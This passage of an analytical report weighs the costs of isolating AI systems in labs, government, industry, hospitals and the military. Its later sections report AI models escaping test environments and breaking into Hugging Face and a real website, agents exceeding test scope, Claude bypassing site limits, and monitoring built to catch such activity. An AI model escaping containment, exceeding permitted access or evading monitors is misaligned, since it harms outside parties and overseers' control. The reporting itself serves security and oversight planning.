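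The result depends heavily on whether the rest of a server can keep working after one accelerator fails. If the other seven could, perhaps by running smaller models, only the failed 1.25 percent of accelerators would be idle at the end of the quarter. The problem is worse in some newer systems, which link 72 accelerators closely enough to work as one machine. At the same failure rate, about 59 percent of these systems would contain a failed accelerator by the end of a quarter. An operator who plans infrequent visits therefore needs software that can keep running when an accelerator fails.

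Another solution is to install spare servers. The site would need about 130 extra to have 1,250 working on the last day of a quarter. Their accelerators alone would cost about $31 million, although the spares could do useful work until others failed. Storing spare parts inside the secure area would be cheaper. About 150 accelerators, inspected on arrival, would cover almost any quarter's failures. Repairs would then not have to wait for deliveries, and an attacker who tampered with one shipment could not predict where its parts would end up.

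Frequent visits give attackers more opportunities. An intruder who can make a server fail can cause a repair visit, and perhaps arrange for an accomplice to do the repair. Choosing the technician and the companions at random, shortly before each visit, would make it harder to send an accomplice.

### Leaving failed machines in place

The most restrictive policy is to seal the room and never repair anything. Microsoft tested this in Project Natick, though to study reliability and energy use, not security. In 2018 it sank a steel container filled with dry nitrogen and more than 850 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Seawater cooled the servers, and nobody could open the container until Microsoft raised it in 2020.

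Over about two years, six of 855 servers (0.7 percent) failed underwater, compared with eight of 135 (5.9 percent) in a matching group on land. The underwater failure rate was about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft's researchers suspected this was because nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does and because there were no people to bump into the equipment. With only 14 failures in total, the true advantage might have been as small as threefold or as large as twentyfold.

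At the 5 percent failure rate in the example, sealing an ordinary AI hall would be a poor idea because about 70 percent of the eight-accelerator servers would have at least one failed chip after three years. If sealing cut failures to an eighth, the share would be 14 percent, which an operator might accept for a particularly sensitive model. But modern AI servers use far more power and run much hotter than the Natick servers did. Filling the hall with nitrogen and keeping people out would not prevent chip failures caused by heat or manufacturing defects.

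Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it was no longer building underwater data centres. It said the project had worked and that it would use the lessons elsewhere, but it did not explain the decision in detail. One reason may have been that a sealed container is difficult to upgrade. This would be a particular problem for AI laboratories, because new accelerators can make old ones uneconomical within a few years.

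An operator can get some of Natick's benefits on land. A locked hall could have filtered, dry air and few visitors, and staff could still open it when too many servers had failed. Seals on the racks would show whether anyone had opened them since the last authorised visit, although a capable attacker may be able to fake a seal.

### Broken parts that cannot go back

Manufacturers normally replace a part under warranty only if the customer returns the broken one. A laboratory may refuse to return it, because a part that no longer works can still hold data. Drives are the obvious risk, since a broken drive may fail to carry out an erase command but a specialist might still be able to read it.

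Accelerators are less of a problem, since their main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. But their circuit boards have small permanent memories for firmware and settings. The SL5 draft would add secret keys and a built-in identity to each accelerator. A thief who extracted that identity might be able to pass off another device as a genuine accelerator, so the laboratory should remove a broken accelerator from its list of trusted devices before taking it out of the rack.

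If the laboratory destroys every failed accelerator and buys the replacement itself, replacing 500 a year at $30,000 each would cost $15 million. That is more than the value of the computing time it would lose with quarterly visits, and 75 times the cost of the extra labour for escorts. Warranty terms are therefore worth negotiating before the purchase. Some manufacturers let customers keep failed drives for an extra fee, and a large buyer could ask for the same arrangement for accelerators, destroying failed units in front of a witness instead of returning them.

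Encryption reduces the number of parts an operator has to destroy. If the operator encrypts a drive from its first day and keeps the key elsewhere, destroying the key makes the data unreadable, even when the drive no longer responds. This doesn't work for a drive that held unencrypted data before it failed. For the most valuable weights, the operator may want to shred the drive as well, in case somebody has copied the key.

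Destroying failed parts also makes it harder to find out why they failed. A manufacturer that examines returned accelerators may discover that a whole batch has the same defect and warn its customers. It can't diagnose a defect from fragments, so the laboratory might keep losing chips to a fault that other customers had already reported. The manufacturer could instead send an engineer to examine the failed parts inside the secure area, under escort and with test equipment that never leaves.

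## Government, industrial and medical deployments

Five questions largely decide whether an organisation can live with strict limits on its AI servers:

1. How bad would a breach be? The worse the harm, the more inconvenience an organisation can justify.
2. Does the task need live data from outside? An isolated model can search an archive, but it can't look up this morning's share prices.
3. How fast does the needed model change? A model that detects worn bearings may be useful for years, while programmers may want a new coding model within months.
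4. How many people need access? An employer can vet a few hundred users, but nobody can vet all the customers of a public chatbot.
5. Are trained staff on site? Without a connection, the vendor can't log in to help.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative and armed guards brought locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. The briefcases held the weights of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet.

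The delivery followed an agreement described in OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, would share the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on Venado, which was by then on a classified network. The laboratory did not mention the briefcases, so that detail depends on Vox's reporting.

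Research on ageing nuclear weapons suits an isolated machine. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and researchers now use the results in simulations that check whether old weapons would still work. The test records don't change, so a model can analyse them without internet access. A leak could help another country build nuclear weapons, so preventing one justifies a lot of inconvenience.

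Los Alamos also already had most of the expensive parts: cleared staff, a secure computer hall, a closed network and a team that runs supercomputers. It keeps some nuclear data on magnetic tapes in a robotic library because the data is too sensitive for an accessible network. Organisations that handle classified data also have people who move files between networks. The US military, for example, trains "data transfer agents" to check and transfer files.

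A newcomer would have to pay for all this and wait for approval. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Vox reports that moving Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer to the classified network cut off a number of scientific projects. Partly for that reason, the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. Both groups could have shared one machine in a connected data centre.

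Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, said demand for the model was overwhelming from the start, and he was surprised at how fast people came to depend on it. The laboratory can't send the excess requests to rented machines. Moving a machine between networks is also expensive because the machine sits idle during the move. If a supercomputer costs $200 million and lasts four years, each idle month wastes about $4 million.

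### Open models for other agencies

Other agencies can use an open model instead of asking a vendor for secret weights. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a June 2026 offer from Palantir, a US data-analysis company. The offer lets US agencies run Nvidia's open Nemotron models on their own isolated computers, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Palantir's software manages deployment, access rights and audit records.

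An open model doesn't need an armed escort, because anyone can download it. The agency only has to check that nobody has altered the files. But if it trains the model on secret records, the new weights may reveal parts of those records and so need the same protection. The agency also has to choose the training data and test the results, work that OpenAI did for o3. Mitchell reports the two companies' plans but no results from an agency using the product.

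The offer is aimed at agencies in fields such as agriculture, education and transport, which may have far fewer cleared staff and secure rooms than Los Alamos. If an isolated service needed ten people at $150,000 a year each, an agency with 200 users would pay $7,500 per user annually. If it already employed eight of the ten for other secret work, the added cost would be only $1,500 per user. An agency that mostly handles public records would probably do better with a private network, keeping an air gap for the few datasets that need one.

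### Control over changes

Governments may also want isolation because it stops the vendor from changing the model. The vendor of a hosted model can replace it overnight, tighten its filters or close the customer's account. A military can't rely on a tool that might start refusing requests during an operation, even if the vendor has a good reason. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic, its partners and the government then worked to fix the problem.

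Fear of vendor control became part of a legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was written without AI surveillance in mind. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

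In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company from sensitive systems. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the Pentagon. Her order describes how Anthropic supplies Claude for national security work:

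- Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and afterwards cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
- The model doesn't change by itself. An update means replacing it with a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test first.
- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.
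- The limits on use exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them.

The government did not dispute that Anthropic lacked such access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it argued that it could not trust the company. Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

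A month later, another court reached the opposite result. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit that the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws. That court heard the challenge to the other designation. At the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

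On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology fell within the Secretary's responsibility.

The technical disagreement is narrower than the two results suggest. The vendor can't change a model once it is on an isolated network, and Lin's order gives good reason to doubt Michael's claim about sabotage during an operation. But the vendor could in principle train the model, before delivery, to behave in ways that tests don't reveal, and an air gap wouldn't prevent that. This risk applies to any vendor, not only Anthropic, and to open models too, since somebody else did the original training.

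A government can reduce this risk by testing each version with questions the vendor has never seen and by keeping an older version ready. It can also compare answers from two vendors' models before acting on them. These steps take staff and time, so frequent upgrades become more expensive.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation the court upheld remains in force. The government maintains that Lin's ruling concerned a separate action and doesn't affect the designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*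 (2026).

The case also shows that a customer can lose the use of a model even when it controls the model's software. In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Any organisation that relies on one isolated model should have a tested replacement, and its contract should specify whether it may keep using the delivered version after a dispute.

### Industrial plants and nuclear power stations

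Factories, power stations and waterworks use operational technology, the computers that monitor and control machinery. An attacker who takes over these computers can injure people or damage equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is joint advice from nine security agencies in seven countries on using AI in these systems.

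The agencies describe a plant's computers as a series of levels, with sensors and valves at the bottom and office networks at the top. Small predictive models typically run on the lower levels, while language models typically run on the office levels, possibly using data copied from below. The agencies think language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions, because they can hallucinate.

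They also recommend pushing data out of the plant network instead of giving the AI system a permanent way in. For a pump, this could work as follows:

1. Sensors measure the pump's vibration, and a server inside the plant network stores the readings.
2. An outward data diode sends copies to an AI server on a separate network.
3. The model predicts that a bearing will fail in about 30 days.
4. A technician reads the warning, inspects the pump and schedules the repair.

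An intruder on the AI server could send the technician false warnings or hide real ones, but could not use the link to send the pump a command. The link also prevents the model from getting extra readings from the plant on demand or slowing the pump down by itself. Waiting a few hours for a technician hardly matters when a fault is 30 days away. A model that had to adjust a valve every second would need to run inside the plant network, and the agencies want people to stay involved in that kind of control.

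The plant produces most of the data such a model needs, so losing internet access is a fairly small drawback. But the model may need to change when the plant does. If engineers switch to a different raw material, for example, the normal vibration pattern may shift and the model may start raising false alarms. Someone on site has to notice this and arrange retraining.

Some industrial devices now come with AI that may need the internet to work. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site or without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep the ability to turn AI features off. The plant should be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. Operators have to keep practising without the AI, because they may lose the skill if it usually does the work.

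Plants often leave patching until a planned shutdown because updating a controller can mean restarting it, and it can't control the process while it restarts. A glass furnace or chemical reactor can't pause for ten minutes. The control system's supplier also has to test the patch with its own software, and the plant has to check afterwards that alarms and safety functions still work.

An unplanned shutdown can cost far more than the patching work. A 1,000-megawatt nuclear reactor that sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in sales each day it is shut down. Reactors typically stop for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, which is a convenient time to update computers that staff can't safely restart while the reactor is running. With an 18-month cycle, a fix released at a random time waits an average of nine months for the next refuelling stop.

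A plant that waits this long to patch needs very good isolation. In the earlier flaw-day example, a connected system patched within seven days had 42 flaw-days a year. With 12 flaws a year and an average wait of 270 days, a plant would have about 65 flaw-days a year if outsiders could reach 2 percent of the flaws. It would have to keep that share below about 1.3 percent to have fewer flaw-days than the connected system.

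An AI server kept outside the control network does not have to follow the controllers' patching schedule. If the pump's AI server is down for an afternoon, the pump keeps running and the technicians rely on their ordinary inspections. Staff can therefore patch the AI server every week and leave the controllers until the next shutdown.

PG&E announced in 2024 that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a system from the start-up Atomic Canyon, on Nvidia hardware at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear power station in California. The system helps staff search the station's huge collection of technical documents and does not operate the reactor. Keeping the search local makes sense because the documents are already on site and US export rules restrict some nuclear information. The system could still invent an answer that misleads a technician, so staff need to check the original document before acting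 on an answer.

Nuclear stations already have guards, background checks and engineers on duty day and night, so restricting physical access to one more server costs them little. A small food factory may have none of these and may rely on an outside company for all its computer maintenance. It can still use a one-way link, but it would struggle to run an isolated AI server without outside help.

### Hospitals and medical devices

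Medical AI often does one narrow job, such as flagging possible bleeding on a brain scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Most have a fixed algorithm, which always gives the same result for the same scan. This lets doctors rely on the error rates the manufacturer measured before the FDA's decision. The scan comes from a machine in the same hospital, so the algorithm can usually work without outside data.

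A fixed algorithm can become less accurate if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. Retraining it may require a new FDA review, and the agency's target for its most common type of review is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. In December 2022 Congress created a faster route, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and it has three parts:

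- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining the algorithm for another make of scanner
- the method for making and testing them, including the data to use and the score the new version must reach
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as the new version passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan, such as using the bleeding detector to look for tumours, would still need a new review.

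The same 2022 law requires manufacturers to patch new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The FDA counts even a USB port as a possible connection, so a manufacturer can't avoid the duty by advising hospitals to keep a device offline. Manufacturers must also list each device's software components and monitor them for flaws. They must fix unacceptable flaws on a regular schedule and critical ones as soon as possible. Many older devices still in use never had to meet these rules.

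The two sets of rules can conflict because a security patch may change a medical result. A bleeding detector depends on an image decoder, an inference engine and drivers, and a new version of any of these may round numbers slightly differently. If the detector raises an alarm at a score of 0.5, a scan that scored 0.5001 before the patch might score 0.4999 after it and raise no alarm. In a hospital that takes 50,000 scans a year, a change affecting one scan in 10,000 would alter five results a year.

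The FDA does not usually require a new review for a change that only improves security. But the manufacturer still has to check that the patch hasn't affected the device's medical performance, and this testing takes time. In 2016 guidance, the FDA gave manufacturers up to 60 days to fix the most serious flaws if they wanted to avoid a formal report. By comparison, US civilian agencies now get three days to fix their most dangerous flaws.

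Automated tests could save some of that time. The manufacturer could run the old and new versions on 3,000 stored scans. If no result changed, it could be about 95 percent confident that the patch would affect fewer than one in 1,000 similar scans. At 20 seconds a scan, running the new version would take about 17 hours. If some results changed, doctors would have to examine them, and the patch might count as a change to the algorithm. Manufacturers could prepare for this by asking the FDA to include replacing the inference engine in the change plan.

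Hospitals may be slow to install a security patch because they have to take equipment out of use to do so. The WannaCry ransomware struck on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. It disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Some hospitals disconnected equipment to protect it. A disconnected scanner can still take images, but staff may have to carry them to the doctor who reads them, and the delay can be dangerous in an emergency.

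Physical access is also hard to restrict in hospitals. They can lock their server rooms, but many devices, such as bedside monitors, are close to patients and visitors. Smaller hospitals often depend on manufacturers to service equipment remotely, so a separate internal network with a vendor connection that staff open only for repairs probably suits them better than an air gap.

### Military use in the field

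Military units often have to accept the drawbacks of a disconnected AI model because they may lose their network connection. Hills block radio signals, enemies jam them, and transmitting can reveal a unit's position. Even a working link may be very slow. At 9,600 bits a second, a 5 MB photograph takes about 70 minutes to send, whereas a 2 KB written report takes less than two seconds. A model running on a vehicle can analyze the photograph there, so the unit only has to send the report.

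Guards keep attackers away from the hardware in a data centre, but an enemy can capture a vehicle or drone in the field and study its hardware in a laboratory for years. The interposer attacks on confidential computing, which otherwise require getting into a guarded building, therefore become a realistic threat.

Destroying the equipment in time is difficult. In April 2001 a US Navy surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. For about 15 minutes after landing, the crew tried to destroy what was on board, using an axe on disk drives and pouring coffee into electronics. They had no formal training for this, and some secret material survived.

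A commander should assume that the enemy will capture some devices, and avoid loading anything that would do lasting damage if it leaked. A small open model is a better choice than a laboratory's secret one. Each device can carry only the data for its current mission and have its own encryption keys, so that capturing one doesn't unlock the others.

Encryption also makes emergency erasure faster. Overwriting a 15 GB model at 200 MB a second takes 75 seconds, but a device can erase the key to an encrypted copy almost instantly. Erasing the key doesn't help if the enemy captures the device while it is running, because the weights are then unencrypted in memory. Designers can make the device erase the key automatically when someone opens the case or nobody has logged in for a while. But a false alarm could leave soldiers without the model during a fight, and they would have to return to base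 to reload it.

The threat of capture also affects how a unit should store secret documents. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) describes the US Air Force's efforts to bring AI close to the fighting, including the problem of making document search respect each user's clearance. Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions recommends a single index that filters results by each user's permissions, because separate collections can lose useful context. That makes sense in a guarded building, but an enemy who captures a device may be able to bypass the filter and read the storage directly. It is therefore safer to leave the most secret documents at base, even if the answers get worse.

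Signed, fixed software works well in the field because soldiers rarely need to install other programs during a mission, and a unit can get a new software image whenever it returns to base. If the unit returns every two weeks, it may wait no longer for patches than many offices do.

The table applies the five questions to each setting.

| Setting | Harm from a breach | Live outside data | Speed of model change | Users | Trained staff on site | Suitable limits |
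|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory | Extreme | Rarely needed | Moderate | Many, all cleared | Yes | Air gap, approved software, guarded rooms |
| Civilian agency | Varies | Often needed | Moderate | Many | Sometimes | Private network, with an air gap for the most secret data |
| Industrial plant | Injuries, damage, lost output | Rarely needed | Slow | Few | Plant engineers, few AI specialists | One-way link out, fixed controllers, separately patched AI server |
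| Hospital | Harm to patients, loss of privacy | Rarely needed for scans | Slow, after testing | Many | Few | Separate network, fixed algorithm, fast security patches |
| Field unit | Exposed plans and positions | Useful but often unavailable | Between missions | Few | Rarely | Offline use, signed software, few secrets on the device |

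## AI laboratories and public AI services

At a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, researchers use the company's models to write code, run experiments and build the next model, while customers use them over the internet. The five questions from the last section have nearly opposite answers for these two uses. The researchers are employees whom the company can vet, they have trained staff nearby, and they can often manage with stored copies of outside data. The customers are millions of strangers, and many of them pay for a model because it can use the web.

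OpenAI divides its safeguards in a similar way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, emphasises containing models during the research stage by using sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for running untrusted code. When OpenAI's own staff start using a model, the focus moves to testing and monitoring its behaviour. For customers, OpenAI concentrates on preventing misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

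Isolating the researchers' copy of a model does little to keep the weights secret if customers use the same model, because a thief can try to steal the copy on the public service. A laboratory that wants the full benefit has to delay releasing its strongest model. If that model would have brought in $100 million a month, a six-month delay costs $600 million in sales, far more than guards and couriers.

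### Why the SL5 draft starts with internal research

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft largely for a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only a year or two from building its own successor. At that stage, they argue, a growing share of a model's economic value comes from the research it does inside the company, so the laboratory loses less by disconnecting it. States also have more reason to steal or sabotage such a model, since it could help build a better one, which could speed up the research further.

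The weak point in this argument is that laboratories pay for research with money from customers, or from investors who expect customers. A laboratory that disconnected its best model would therefore need another one good enough to sell.

The argument is stronger on practical grounds, because AI research needs little live data. Suppose a laboratory imports 1,000 new papers a day at 2 MB each. The 2 GB would pass through a 1-gigabit data diode in 16 seconds, and even if screening took a day, the model would receive the papers only a day late. The one-way link would still prevent some work, such as running experiments on a competitor's hosted model.

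### RAND's view of models on the internet

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could secure a model that interacts with the internet against OC5 attacks, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Its SL5 measures isolate the weights completely except in production use, so a company that adopted all of them would still be less secure wherever it served customers.

A public service has to process requests from strangers, and some of the software that handles them will have unreported flaws. A state with 1,000 specialists can search every layer for these flaws and try again after each failure. If the attackers had ten independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, they would have about a 65 percent chance of getting in. Against an isolated system, they would have to recruit an insider, tamper with a delivery or enter the building, and those attempts are slower and riskier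 to repeat.

RAND's judgement still seems right. The SL5 draft, the most detailed plan since then, aims for SL5 by removing outside connections and has no version for a public service. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that encrypted links between a laboratory's own guarded sites can withstand an attack by a state, and those links are much easier to defend than a public website.

AI could eventually change this, because models might find a service's flaws before an attacker does, although attackers will have capable models too. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models.

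### What the response to Hugging Face cost OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). The SL5 draft describes a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat, but version 0.1 has no measures specific to such models. The threat from misbehaving models led the laboratories to disconnect their models sooner than fear of foreign spies did.

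OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) is the best available evidence of how much such restrictions disrupt a laboratory's work. Immediately after the incident, the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a safer, more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload (an individual job, such as a training run or a test) to decide whether it could resume. Some could restart under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

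OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. Many of those tasks involve running code or using tools, so network restrictions affect it more than they affect training on a fixed collection of text.

OpenAI's largest planned run of this type was still on hold on 18 August. So were a significant number of workloads involving Astra, an unreleased model that the company thought might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. These workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

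OpenAI said the engineering brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It gave no total, but at the $2 an hour used earlier, a two-week pause would cost about $6.7 million for every 10,000 idle accelerators. OpenAI presumably used some of them for other work. The delay to its next models may have mattered more, but nobody outside the company can estimate what that cost.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as the model Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If 10,000 accelerators did this work for a year, monitoring would need the equivalent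 of another 2,000, worth about $35 million. That is more than five times the cost of leaving the 10,000 idle for two weeks.

The monitoring also takes staff time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. An alert about a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A researcher may therefore lose an overnight experiment if nobody can show in time that an action was harmless.

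Isolation did not cause all of these costs. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), and the assessment of Astra would have required some slowdown anyway. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that product work, most deployment and most research continued. OpenAI was also refitting systems designed for a network connection, which probably costs more than designing them for isolation. A company under criticism also has some incentive to show that its caution was expensive.

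### Frontier training without the internet

Despite the August controls, a configuration mistake let another internal model get online during a training run on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). The Reuters report in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October fits the later date. The two pauses totalled about 25 days.

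OpenAI announced on 23 October that its frontier training now runs without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline environments and distinguishes them from the settings in which customers use its released models. One reason for the distinction is that a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

OpenAI's models now practise on cached copies and simulations of the web, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026). OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until it has better safeguards. Constantin adds that complete isolation isn't possible yet because some tests need outside connections to run and to let people watch them.

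A cached web is large but manageable. A billion pages of 100 KB each would occupy 100 TB, which a 1-gigabit diode could transfer in about nine days. Refreshing 1 percent of the pages each day would take a little over two hours. Every run also uses the same pages, so researchers can repeat an experiment without wondering whether a website has changed.

A cached page can't accept a booking or respond to a login, so engineers have to build simulated sites for those tasks. Real websites change their layouts, fail halfway through a payment and contain mistakes that nobody thought to simulate. A model trained to use websites only on simulations may handle these problems badly when customers start using it.

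OpenAI tested the new environments by having teams of its strongest models attack them, using hundreds of billions of tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 300 billion would cost $3 million, less than half the two-week idling cost in the earlier example. The models found flaws, and OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects as a result. They found no easy escape route that OpenAI's monitors would miss, though OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws it doesn't know about.

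KSL reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system the day before. By then, OpenAI's ongoing review of its agents had led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

### Should safety tests have internet access?

Testers have good reason to give a model internet access, because without it the model may appear safer than it is. A human hacker can look up a flaw and download a program to exploit it. A model that can't do the same may fail the test, and the laboratory may then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

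On 25 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began a test in which AI agents were supposed to break into a simulated network and leave everything else alone. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could find their own tools and work more like real attackers (OpenAI, 2026). It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

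AISI identified 19 events in which agents acted outside the scope of the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. AISI had told the agents which simulated networks to attack but not how they were allowed to use the open internet, and it considers this omission a possible contributing cause. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Monitoring outbound traffic can therefore be useful even when a network is deliberately open, although in this case the test had already been running for three days when the transfers were detected.

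A model can attack real systems during a test that is wrongly assumed to be isolated. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, ran exercises that were supposed to have no internet access, and told the models so, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected. The made-up target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that website, apparently treating it as part of the simulation. Irregular has found no effect beyond the site's own data. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had also hacked an outside system after a testing company's configuration mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

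Irregular's case partly supports better isolation, since nobody meant that test to be online. RAND recommends running software inside the isolated area that keeps trying to reach the internet. This check would probably have revealed the mistake before the model found it.

On 9 October, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, Constantin reports. Southern (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. A test that sends a form to a real business affects people who never agreed to take part, even if the model had no harmful aim.

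Ammon News notes that employees of the leading laboratories had long insisted that training models in sandboxes cut off from the internet would be nearly infeasible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would require researchers to "essentially be embedded" in them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the expense for a company acting alone.

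That objection applies mainly to disconnecting a whole data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic disconnect the models during training or testing, and their staff can still work from an ordinary office. Even the SL5 draft allows remote offices, though researchers would have to work in a specially built room rather than at home. Adler's point about acting alone is also weaker now that two of the main competitors have introduced restrictions within two weeks of each other.

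There is still a strong case for connected tests when the aim is to find out what a real attacker could do with the model. As a compromise, testers could give the model a local library of hacking tools and a cached web, and add a live connection only if it fails for lack of something specific. They could then fetch that one item themselves, although this takes more staff time and testers may not recognise which missing item mattered. OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees test conditions with outside testers, including when to allow internet access and when to stop a test.

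### Training one model at several sites

The SL5 draft requires large transfers between weight enclaves to travel on physical media. This causes few problems for running a finished model, because a courier can take a 1 TB model to each of ten data centres once and the data centres can then serve it for months. Training is much harder to split across sites because they have to keep exchanging updates to the model.

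In ordinary training, each group of accelerators works on different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The system combines these changes, updates every copy of the model and starts the next step. If the changes take up 1 TB and a step takes ten seconds, a site has to send 800 gigabits a second. A connection that fast would defeat the purpose of the cap on outgoing data, since an attacker could use it to copy the whole model out in ten seconds.

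With couriers, each site would train its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites would combine the results later. Suppose copying, checking and carrying the drives takes six hours, and the sites wait for the combined model before they continue.

| Time between exchanges | Training steps in between | Computing time lost to waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 6,480 | 25% |
| Two days | 15,120 | 12.5% |
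| One week | 58,320 | 3.6% |

With daily exchanges, waiting for the drives would cost $120,000 a day for every 10,000 accelerators. Longer intervals waste less time, but the copies drift further apart, and combining very different copies can produce a poor model. The sites could also keep training while the drives are in transit, but they would then have to merge the combined changes into copies that had already trained for another six hours.

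The draft proposed a daily courier for reinforcement learning. That seems a sensible place to start, since much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into having the model attempt tasks, which a site can do for hours with a slightly old copy of the model. Nobody knows how much using older copies would worsen the final model.

Thiergart and colleagues list the problem as an open question and ask for help with it. If security researchers could show that several encryptors in a row adequately protect a long-distance link, the requirement might change. If not, having to use physical media could rule out training across sites. A laboratory would then need all its training accelerators in one place, with enough electricity to run them, and a fire or sabotage there could stop all its training.

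### Switching to SL5 within six months

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. A laboratory would make the slow preparations years ahead but keep working normally until activation, to avoid the full operating cost before the danger justifies it. Its new buildings can run ordinary workloads in the meantime.

OpenAI's experience suggests that six months is ambitious. About a month after the Hugging Face incident, many workloads still had to be moved. After three months, OpenAI had taken frontier training offline but could not yet achieve complete isolation, even though it was attempting much less than SL5. However, the Task Force wants laboratories to spend years preparing for the change, and OpenAI had not done so.

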